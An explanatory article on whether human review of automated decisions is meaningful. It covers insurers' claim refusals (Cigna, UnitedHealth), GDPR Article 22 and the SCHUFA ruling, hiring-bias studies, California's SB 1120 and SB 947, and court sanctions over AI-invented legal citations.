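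That could change as AI becomes routine. Sánchez, who draws on the same work, warns that a doctor who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. If most radiologists start using detection software, a patient could argue that a competent radiologist would have re-examined the area it marked. Ignoring the Epic alerts would be easier to defend, since roughly seven in eight were false.

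Someone other than the doctor often pays the compensation. Her hospital may have to pay as her employer, and it may also be at fault if it bought a tool without testing it. In England the NHS normally pays for the negligence of its hospital doctors. NHS Resolution, which handles those claims, has received its first ones in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 article by the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol that Sánchez cites. The manufacturer can be liable for a defective product, and new EU rules that expressly treat software as a product apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. A patient would still have to show that the defect caused the injury, which may be difficult if a doctor reviewed the tool's output.

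Sokol advises doctors to record a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, beyond the fact that the software produced it. This record would help a court. It would also cover both decisions, whereas officials using the Home Office's IPIC tool reportedly have to explain only their rejections. But it adds paperwork, and busy doctors may soon start using a stock phrase.

### A refusal every 1.2 seconds

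In the United States, insurers usually pay only for care that is "medically necessary", and company doctors, who never meet the patient, review whether a claim qualifies. If the insurer refuses, the patient's own doctor may still recommend the treatment, but the insurer has made the final decision for a patient who can't pay for it.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a news service for investors and lawyers, reported on how doctors at the insurer Cigna refused claims. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. If the two did not match, a company doctor could sign the refusal without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor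 described approving refusals in batches of fifty.

Cigna answered that PxDx is simple sorting software that does not use AI, and that its checks happen after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from receiving care. Both points have some merit, but whether the software counts as AI does not affect how carefully the doctor reviewed the claim. A patient who has already had the test still gets a bill, and the next patient may decide to go without the test.

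A better defence would be that the medical judgment went into writing the list. The commander who set her air defences at 18:00 decided about a whole class of objects in advance, and perhaps Cigna's experts did the same for tests. That defence would work if nearly every claim outside the list were unjustified. But missiles that fly low and fast towards a base are much more alike than patients are. ProPublica reported that Cigna refused a claim for a vitamin D test from Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. He appealed, and an outside reviewer eventually found that the test had been necessary. Whoever wrote the list could not have considered his medical history, and the doctor who signed the refusal did not look at it.

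### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns care that patients still needed. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older people would stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The program compared each patient with about six million others in its database. UnitedHealth used it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the government's insurance for people over 65.

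An estimate like this can help with planning. A family might want to know that most people with a similar fracture go home after 17 days. It becomes a problem if it sets the date when payment stops. STAT, a medical news site, reported in November 2023 that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's forecasts. If that is accurate, the staff had very little power to act on what they saw at the bedside, and Sterz and colleagues would call their right to disagree a pseudo-option.

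That month, families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. One plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in a fall at 91. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after a few weeks, although his family said he still needed it. His family then paid for about a year of care until he died.

The 90% error rate that the complaint attributes to nH Predict is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of members appeal, or perhaps two patients for every 1,000 refusals. Those patients probably had stronger cases than average, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. The low number of appeals is also worrying because a company that loses almost every appeal can still save money if hardly anyone appeals.

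UnitedHealth says the program is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, which medical directors make according to Medicare's rules. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to deal fairly. UnitedHealth had written in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The families can therefore argue that they paid for human judgment and did not receive it when a doctor signed off on the program's forecast, though they still have to prove that this happened.

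Medicare's rules have become clearer since Lokken's fall. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. The following month, the agency that runs Medicare explained that a plan may use software to forecast how long a patient will need to stay, but may not end payment based on that forecast alone.

Patients have less recourse against an insurer, even one whose reviewer spent 1.2 seconds on the case, than against a doctor. If a hospital doctor negligently sends a patient home too early, the patient can sue for the injury. But if an employer's health plan wrongly refuses to pay for the stay, the Supreme Court's 2004 ruling in *Aetna Health v. Davila* generally limits the patient to recovering the benefit itself, not damages for the resulting injury.

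### California's Senate Bill 1120

California responded with Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect on 1 January 2025. Under the act, AI or other software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether care is medically necessary. Because the act also covers "other software tools", Cigna's point about simple sorting would not exempt an insurer.

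Requiring a doctor would have achieved little by itself, since licensed doctors had signed Cigna's refusals too. The law's more important part says what the clinician must review and consider:

- the recommendation of the doctor or other provider who asked for the treatment;
- the patient's medical history, where it applies;
- the patient's individual clinical circumstances.

Nobody can consider a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but the law sets no minimum time and does not say how thorough a clinician must be. An insurer could show the reviewer a one-paragraph summary written by AI and call it the patient's history. Whether the summary was enough would depend on what it left out, which the reviewer could not know without the full record.

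Software may still approve care without human review, which makes sense because a patient whose treatment is approved doesn't need a second opinion. Allowing this gives insurers a reason to automate approvals and lets clinicians spend their time on refusals.

The software also must not base its output solely on data about groups of patients, which rules out ending someone's care just because similar patients went home after 17 days. It must not discriminate, and insurers must review its performance periodically. A clinician looking at one case at a time could hardly check for discrimination. Sánchez recounts an audit of a widely used program that chose patients for extra care, using past spending to measure how ill they were. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, the program overlooked many of them. In a simulation, measuring illness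 directly raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The law does not cover a large share of the population. California's insurance rules generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage plans, so the law would not have protected Lokken even if he had lived there. They also do not apply to employers who pay their workers' medical bills directly, as many large employers do. And the ban covers only decisions about medical necessity, so an insurer can still let software refuse a claim because a form is missing or the policy excludes the treatment.

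California's Department of Managed Health Care and Department of Insurance can both enforce the law and inspect insurers' software, and the Department of Managed Health Care can fine health plans. Neither appears to have announced a penalty under the AI provisions by late November 2026. Insurers may be complying, or the regulators may not have looked closely. Patients can ask for an independent medical review of a refusal, but each review can correct only that decision and does not reveal how long the company's doctor spent on it.

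Regulators could check whether clinicians review a file before refusing treatment by asking each insurer for its computer logs. These should show when a clinician opened the file, which pages they viewed and when they signed the refusal. ProPublica's figure of 1.2 seconds per case came from Cigna's internal records, so at least one insurer was recording review times.

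## Credit scores, hiring and dismissal

California's SB 1120 protects patients by naming the professional who must decide, while the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers important decisions about anyone, including those made by banks, employers and landlords. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without any human intervention.

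Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

Under the EU guidelines quoted earlier, a company cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by hiring someone just to click "refuse". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but some courts have reasoned in the same way. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case about Uber drivers who had lost their accounts after software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found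 that their involvement was little more than a symbolic act and treated the decisions as automated.

### The SCHUFA ruling

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A bank refused a loan to a person known in the court papers as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained in outline how its scoring worked, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

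OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse and, when that failed, went to court in Wiesbaden. The court there asked the EU Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice said it could, if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

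The court got there in three steps:

- "Decision" has a broad meaning in the GDPR and can include the result of a calculation.
- Software produced the score by profiling, meaning that it used personal data to predict a person's behaviour.
- The score had a significant effect on OQ, because, on the facts the Wiesbaden court described, a bank refuses a loan in almost every case where the score is too low.

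The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could have asked the bank to explain it, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but it would have had no duty to explain because it would not legally have made a decision.

The ruling makes it harder to hide a decision by dividing it between two companies. Credit scoring can still be legal under one of the exceptions. The judges left the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided a valid one, though they expressed serious doubts.

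The court did not say how much reliance is "strong". Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores without looking at anything else. At another, a loan officer reads each applicant's payslips and bank statements and approves a third of the low scorers. The first bank draws strongly on the score, and the second probably doesn't. A third bank's officer might also read every file but still refuse 98% of low scorers, because the score is accurate and the files confirm it. What the officer reads before deciding is therefore better evidence of reliance than how often she agrees with the score. The same is true of a judge who sees a defendant's risk score.

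A second case concerned the right to an explanation. An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had actually used her data, and that a formula would not be enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

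### How later laws test human involvement

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies even when a person really does decide. The act treats software for hiring, promotion, dismissal and credit scoring as high-risk. Providers must design it so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Employers and banks must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

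Awareness may not help much, because the doctors described earlier still reasoned worse with faulty AI advice after a 20-hour course on AI. The act also requires little proof that oversight works in a particular case. It generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit systems.

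The UK has kept Article 22's test of whether a decision is based solely on automated processing, but has changed the legal consequences of meeting it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision meets the test if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations that specify what does or does not count as meaningful.

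The hiring manager who glances at applicants marked red and rejects them is still making automated decisions, but British data law now generally allows these unless they involve sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The employer must tell applicants about the decision and allow them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Careful human review therefore happens only after the rejection, and only for applicants who ask. As the UnitedHealth case showed, very few people may do so.

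California's privacy regulator has a more detailed test. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group for software companies, summarises it in a letter to a state senator. A decision has human involvement only if the reviewer:

- knows how to interpret and use the software's output;
- analyses the output together with other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

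From 1 January 2027, a business that fails this test when it hires, promotes, suspends or dismisses someone must explain beforehand how it uses the software. It must also generally let people opt out or appeal to a human who can change the result.

The test resembles the conditions of knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, although it does not address tiredness or workload. A business that passes the test is exempt from these duties. During drafting, critics told the regulator that employers could rely heavily on software and keep a human reviewer in name only. The regulator had considered covering software that was a "key factor" in a human decision, but dropped the idea to focus on riskier uses and make the rules easier to follow.

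### What recruiters do with AI recommendations

All these tests assume that a person who looks at the right information will correct the software. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested that assumption in a 2025 experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 high- and low-status jobs. They matched the main candidates' résumés for quality and signalled race through names and group memberships. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI, which in some rounds favoured candidates of one race.

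Participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates when they had no AI or when its recommendations favoured no race. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants chose candidates from that group up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed them. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit stereotypes about race and status.

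The participants were not deciding who would get a real job, and professional recruiters might resist more. They also gave up little by following the AI, because the candidates were equally good. If two applicants seem equal and the software recommends one, choosing that one is a reasonable way to break the tie. The discrimination shows only when someone adds up many such choices, so a careful reviewer who considers one vacancy at a time could miss it.

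A study of real recruiters had more encouraging results. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could check these recommendations before searching the database, or skip them and only search. They did not see names, photos or genders.

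The researchers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men whom they contacted. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment by this measure. At 0.8, recruiters who contact 100 out of every 10,000 men would contact 80 out of every 10,000 women. American regulators use 0.8 as a rough threshold for possible discrimination.

| How the candidates were chosen | Ratio of women to men |
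|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.699 |
| Recruiter skipped the recommendations and searched | 0.813 |
| Recruiter checked the recommendations and also searched | 0.854 |
| – of these, candidates picked from the recommendations | 0.791 |
| – of these, candidates found in the later search | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of human and AI is "more than the sum of its parts". The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because recruiters chose when to check the recommendations, and they may have checked them for different kinds of jobs than they skipped. The software's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 on the vacancies where recruiters checked them. Since the average for all vacancies was 0.699, the ratio on the skipped vacancies must have been roughly 0.68. A gap of about 0.03 therefore existed before any recruiter acted, and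 it could explain most of the 0.04 difference between 0.813 and 0.854.

The improvement from 0.710 to 0.791 is better evidence, because it compares the software's top recommendations with the recruiters' picks from the recommended list for the same vacancies. Recruiters corrected part of the software's bias, and the matches do not appear to have been worse as a result, since candidates were no less likely to respond positively when the list was more balanced. But the ratio does not adjust for who was qualified for each job, and Jobindex does not know who was hired.

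The two studies differ in ways that could explain the results. Jobindex recruiters could search for people the software had missed, while the participants in Washington had to choose from the candidates in front of them. The recruiters also could not see the trait on which the software was biased. Even so, their lists varied a lot from month to month. Kaya and Bogers suspect this was because managers told recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods.

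Better software may also make recruiters less careful, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel". Kaya and Bogers cite his experiments, in which experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI, and did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was good.

### California's law on dismissal by AI

A rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, but a dismissed employee may lose their income and health insurance at once. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers private employers and most public ones, including cities and school districts.

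The law bars an employer from relying "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer cannot use the output. The reviewer can therefore block the use of the output, which is more than the privacy rules offer.

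The standard for corroboration is less demanding. The reviewer may use the data behind the system's output "or" other relevant information, such as personnel files, colleagues' reviews or interviews with witnesses. The word "or" means that reviewers need not provide their own evidence, although TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that they must. An earlier draft would have required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis from June.

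National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives an example that shows why reviewers need to look beyond the data the software used. Software reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. A reviewer opens her personnel file, sees that she was on legally protected leave, and rejects the output. If he had checked only the timecards, he would have found the same absences and confirmed the dismissal. Such a mistake is plausible, since Meta employees have complained that when the company chose whom to lay off, biased AI tools "disproportionately selected" people who had taken medical leave, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*.

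The dismissed employee must receive a separate written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output. The notice must name someone to contact, and the employee can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. The employer does not have to describe the corroborating evidence. An earlier version would have required that, along with the name of the software and its vendor, according to Mondaq's *Can AI Fire Your Employees?*

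### Exceptions and remedies

The law does not cover hiring, pay or promotion. The June draft included independent contractors and "deactivation", the usual term for closing a gig worker's account, but the law leaves out both. Uber and Lyft were among the companies that opposed the draft. California treats most of their drivers as contractors, so the law does not protect those drivers when software closes their accounts. Uber drivers in Europe have won a case over such closures under Article 22.

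There are two further exceptions:

- A union contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly, sets out pay and working conditions, and provides its own protection against management by algorithm.
- Employers may use a system when federal law or a federal contract on aircraft development, defence, national security or space requires it, or when they reasonably need it to comply.

Employees cannot sue under the law. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version would have let them. The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations and order temporary relief, and public prosecutors can bring cases. The penalty is $500 per violation. In court, these officials can also seek an injunction, punitive damages and legal costs.

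The rule on proof helps the employee more than the fine does. Once someone has shown that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. An employer that kept no record of the review would struggle to do so. Separate civil rights rules require employers to keep the data from these systems for four years. The clause on proof refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and does not mention termination, probably because of careless editing, so an employer could argue that the clause does not apply to an ordinary layoff.

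### What employers and unions objected to

Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. He called its restrictions "overly broad" and wanted to see first how well the privacy regulator's new rules worked, according to Elletson (2025) in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. SB 7 would have covered hiring, promotions and contractors, and in most cases would have required employers to give notice before using the software, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

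The Business Software Alliance made the same complaint about timing, since SB 947 takes effect six months after employers have to comply with the privacy rules. It also warned that one dismissal could fall under several sets of rules with different definitions. Overlapping rules are a burden, particularly for a small firm without a lawyer. But the two laws overlap less than the group suggests, because SB 947 covers an employer whose competent reviewer relies heavily on the software, while the privacy rules exempt that employer.

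A stronger objection is that the meaning of "primarily" is unclear. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), courts will probably have to settle it. Suppose a manager gives equal weight to a productivity score and her own impression, but her impression comes partly from seeing the score every week. It is hard to say whether she relies primarily on the software. A cautious employer can avoid the problem by corroborating every dismissal in which a score played a part, which is sensible anyway.

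"Discipline" is vague too. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, objected to SB 7 because the word could include verbal warnings and schedule changes, and SB 947 does not define it either. A broader business coalition feared expensive lawsuits and thought the law would discourage tools that could make decisions less biased. Removing employees' right to sue addresses much of the concern about lawsuits, and the Jobindex results suggest that human review and software can reduce bias together.

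The unions wanted a tougher law. In the Los Angeles Times' *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial intelligence* (2026), Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, rejected the usual advice to compromise with business, saying unions could not win safeguards by cooperating with "bosses who want no guardrails". Her federation sponsored SB 947 and praised Newsom when he signed it, although the bill no longer covered contractors or included a right to sue.

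Supporters of the bill cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a company that offers help with job applications. In the survey, 60% of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those, or about one manager in eight overall, said they let it make final decisions without human input. This evidence is weak because the managers described their own behaviour and may have understood "final decisions" in different ways. Still, the law would be worthwhile even if only a modest number of managers did this.

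### Forty dismissals in an hour

Imagine a warehouse company whose software scores 600 employees on speed and attendance and recommends dismissing 40. A manager confirms all 40 dismissals, spending an average of 90 seconds on each.

| Rule | What the manager must have done | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Considered the relevant data, with authority and competence to change the decision | Automated decisions, which need an exception |
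| UK law | Been meaningfully involved | Automated decisions, which data law allows if the employees can contest them |
| California privacy rules | Analysed the score and other relevant information, with authority to change the decision | No human involvement, so the duties on notice and on opting out or appealing apply |
| SB 947 | Corroborated the decision | Unclear if she checked only the data behind the score |

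Under SB 947, the company almost certainly relied primarily on the software. If the manager opened only the list, a prosecutor could argue that the company relied solely on the software, since her clicks added no information. If she opened each person's timecards and confirmed the absences, the company could say that she corroborated the decision with the data behind the output. The law sets no minimum review time and does not require her to look for an innocent explanation. An employee on protected leave would lose her job either way, though she could still sue under the laws that protect her leave.

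A manager can make some dismissal decisions in ninety seconds. If the company must dismiss drivers who no longer hold a licence, the manager can look up forty licences in an hour and be right about nearly all of them. Low scores for speed or attendance take longer to judge because the reasons for them vary. One man may have been slow because his scanner was broken, and another because his supervisor gave him the heaviest goods.

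If each dismissal counts as one violation, the fines would total $20,000. A 15-minute review per person would take the manager ten hours instead of one. If her time costs the company $60 an hour, the extra nine hours would cost $540, so the review would pay for itself even if the chance of being fined were only about 3%. If a proper review meant two hours of interviews per person, the extra cost would be $4,740, and the chance of a fine would have to be about 24% for the review to pay for itself. The fine may therefore be enough to make employers check files, but probably not to make them talk to people unless the Labor Commissioner inspects often or prosecutors win damages.

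The company pays the fine, so the law does not turn the manager into a moral crumple zone. But it does little to help her use her veto. It forbids retaliation against employees who exercise their rights under the law or report a violation, and a manager who simply concludes that ten of the forty scores are misleading has not clearly done either. If her boss expects forty dismissals by noon, she may have to accuse the company of breaking the law to be protected from retaliation.

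## Judges and lawyers who sign work prepared with AI

Lawyers must sign the documents they file and judges must sign their orders, whereas no rule required the warehouse manager in the last example to sign a dismissal. The law holds lawyers and judges responsible for what they sign, even if somebody else wrote it.

The signature is among the law's oldest ways of assigning responsibility. England's Statute of Frauds of 1677 let a landowner back out of a sale unless he or his agent had signed a written record of it. By 1842, American federal courts treated a lawyer's signature on some pleadings as a promise that there was "good ground for the suit". Clerks and junior lawyers have long drafted papers for other people to sign, so signing papers drafted by software extends an old practice.

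### What Rule 11 requires

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs signatures in American federal civil cases. At least one lawyer must sign every motion or other written paper, or the party must sign if they have no lawyer. Whoever presents the paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that:

- they are not filing it for an improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
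- existing law supports its legal arguments, or there is a serious case for changing the law;
- its factual claims and denials have a basis in evidence.

The rule requires a proper inquiry more than a correct result. A lawyer who reads a case and misunderstands it may well have complied, but one who cites a case she never opened has not made the inquiry she certified, even if the case is real. In 1989 the Supreme Court called the signer's duty personal and nondelegable, and since 1993 the signer's law firm has normally shared responsibility.

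If the other side asks for sanctions, the signer has 21 days to avoid them by withdrawing or correcting the filing. The signer gets no grace period when a judge acts on her own initiative, so federal courts in New York require her to find bad faith before imposing sanctions.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

The first well-known case of invented citations began when a passenger, Roberto Mata, said a serving cart had hurt his knee on an Avianca flight. The airline asked the court to dismiss his claim. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, used ChatGPT to look for precedents for the reply. He was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it.

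At least six of the decisions cited in the filing by Mata's lawyers did not exist, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about such errors. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, Mata's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

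LoDuca had not read any of the cases cited in the filing he signed. He trusted a colleague, which is understandable, but by signing he certified that he had made an inquiry when he had not. Unlike an officer with twenty seconds for each name on a target list, he had time to look the cases up and could have refused to sign.

### More than two thousand cases

Charlotin's database held 129 cases in about May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. It held 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company, reported that it had reached 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States. The database had grown by about five cases a day since 17 May.

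The count has grown partly because Charlotin adds older decisions as he finds them. Many entries also concern people without lawyers. But the count leaves out every invented case that nobody noticed, and there is no official figure to compare it with. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it does not systematically track such incidents.

Lawyers who use specialist software still have to check its citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering produced false information 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may do better, but lawyers would have to check the citations even if the rate were 1%, because one fake citation in a hundred can mislead a court.

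### A lawyer who lost his client's case

National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes one of the heaviest recent penalties, in a trademark dispute between the toy company Flycatcher and a rival in New York. In June 2025 the rival's lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. When Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain, his answer contained another false citation. While that matter was pending, he proposed a further brief that cited another nonexistent case.

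He testified that he had found cases through an internet search and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He had never checked the citations himself. A language model can generate a fake case and also pass it in review, though he may have seen each round as a safeguard.

Judge Failla wrote that she "does not oppose the use of AI" in legal work. She found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith because he either knew his citations were unsound or had avoided finding out. She added that submitting cases he had not read would by itself have broken Rule 11. On 5 February 2026 she entered a default judgment against his client, who therefore lost without a decision on the merits. On 9 October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the money went to the lawyers who had uncovered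 the false citations, and that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect it directly.

The default judgment is harder to justify than the fees. The client hired the lawyer, and the law generally binds clients to what their lawyers do, but a toy company can hardly be expected to check the citations in a brief. It can sue him for malpractice, but it would have to pay for a second lawsuit to recover what it lost in the first. On the other hand, fines had not stopped lawyers in hundreds of earlier cases, and this lawyer had continued after a direct warning.

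A signature also means little if the signer did not work on the document. In another New York case, a magistrate judge found that LiveVideo's lawyer had let other people use his electronic filing account for papers he did not write, review or authorise. One, which bore his typed name, still contained the line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". The court fined the lawyer together with his client and referred him for discipline, according to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*.

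Some judges now require more than a signature. Judge John Cronan in New York requires lawyers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they "personally reviewed the filing for accuracy". Bloomberg Law's *Pro-AI Policies Embraced by Court Advisory Panel* (2026) reports that an advisory committee of New York's state courts prefers to rely on a certification "implicit in the act of signing the paper". The committee is probably right that an extra form adds little, because Rule 11 already covers false citations whatever their source. A reminder might help a careless lawyer, but Failla's warning had no effect on the lawyer in her case.

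### Two judges withdraw their orders

Two federal judges issued orders with similar errors in the summer of 2025. Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. His opinion contained invented quotations and misstated earlier cases. Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties unconnected to the case, misquoted the law and cited sworn declarations by people who did not appear in the record.

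Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges in October to ask whether they had used AI. Neals (2025) replied that a law student intern had used ChatGPT to research the opinion, against the rules of his chambers and the student's law school. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public court documents, and blamed "a lapse in human oversight".

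Both judges said that staff had published an early draft before the usual review. But a court order has force because a judge has approved it, and neither judge told the Senate whether he had read the draft before it went out. Either his staff had in effect made the final decision in his name, or he had read the draft and missed errors that the lawyers in the case soon found. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* refers to orders "that the judges approved", which fits better with the judges having read the drafts.

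The two judges chose different remedies. Neals put his verbal ban on generative AI into writing and tightened his review of drafts. Wingate now has a second clerk check every draft independently, and staff must print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final version.

Wingate's remedy seems stronger because a clerk who cannot find a case to print will notice the error, whether a machine or a tired colleague made it. A ban works only if people obey it, and Neals's intern had already ignored two bans. Other judges and law professors also criticised the ban, but because they think courts have more to gain by learning to use the technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

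### Did lawyers and judges answer equally?

Grassley thought the judges had been treated too leniently. He said that courts had fined lawyers, removed them from cases and referred them for disbarment over such errors, and that a lawyer "can't excuse an error-ridden brief by blaming a paralegal".

| Case | Who used AI | Response when others found the errors | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | A lawyer, whose colleague signed | Stood by the fake cases and supplied fake copies | $5,000 fine; letters of explanation |
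| Flycatcher | The lawyer who signed | Filed two more false citations | Client lost the case; lawyer owes $38,877.59 |
| CorMedix (Neals) | An intern | Withdrew the opinion and later issued another | Letter to the Senate; new chambers rules |
| Mississippi (Wingate) | A law clerk | Replaced the order three days after issuing it | Letter to the Senate; new chambers rules |

The table overstates the difference. Both groups of lawyers made things worse after being caught, and Judges Castel and Failla relied on that conduct when they found bad faith. The judges whose own orders were at issue withdrew them fairly quickly. A lawyer who withdraws a faulty brief within Rule 11's 21-day window can also escape sanctions under that procedure, so a fair comparison would be with lawyers who corrected themselves promptly.

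The judges had to explain less than lawyers do. Wingate at first called his errors "clerical" and declined to say how they had happened, according to a Reuters report cited in *A Code of Artificial Conduct*, an article on New York's court policy. He later told the Senate that "clerical" meant a failure to confirm information rather than a flaw in the legal reasoning. The word understates the errors, which included citing people who had no part in the case. He explained what had happened only after a senator wrote to him, whereas a judge can order a lawyer to explain within days and under oath.

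Rule 11 does not apply to judges. Nobody can sue a judge for damages over a ruling, which protects judges from losing parties who want revenge. A higher court can reverse the ruling, but that corrects only the outcome. A judicial council can reprimand the judge for misconduct, and Congress can impeach the judge, though impeachment is far too severe for a bad citation. A judge's error may also do more damage than a lawyer's, since a brief is only a request to the court, while Wingate's order bound state officials as soon as he issued it.

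Both mistakes were caught because well-funded parties had lawyers who checked. Grassley worried that someone without a lawyer might never have found them, which is a good reason for courts to check their own work before they publish.

### Guidance for judges

The federal courts issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, after both faulty orders but before Grassley wrote. They have not published it. According to the Administrative Office's letter to the Senate, the guidance warns judges not to delegate "core judicial functions", including deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that users independently verify everything the software produces and reminds them that they are responsible for the result. It leaves judges to consider whether to disclose that they used AI.

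Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the courts' AI task force, said in September 2026 that the group had made 30 recommendations and might present more within a year, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. He said his court uses AI to turn handwritten appeals into readable text. People without lawyers filed 49% of the court's appeals in the previous year. Three appeals courts also use AI to check whether documents meet their formatting rules. The software does not reject appeals, and staff can ask the filer for a corrected version.

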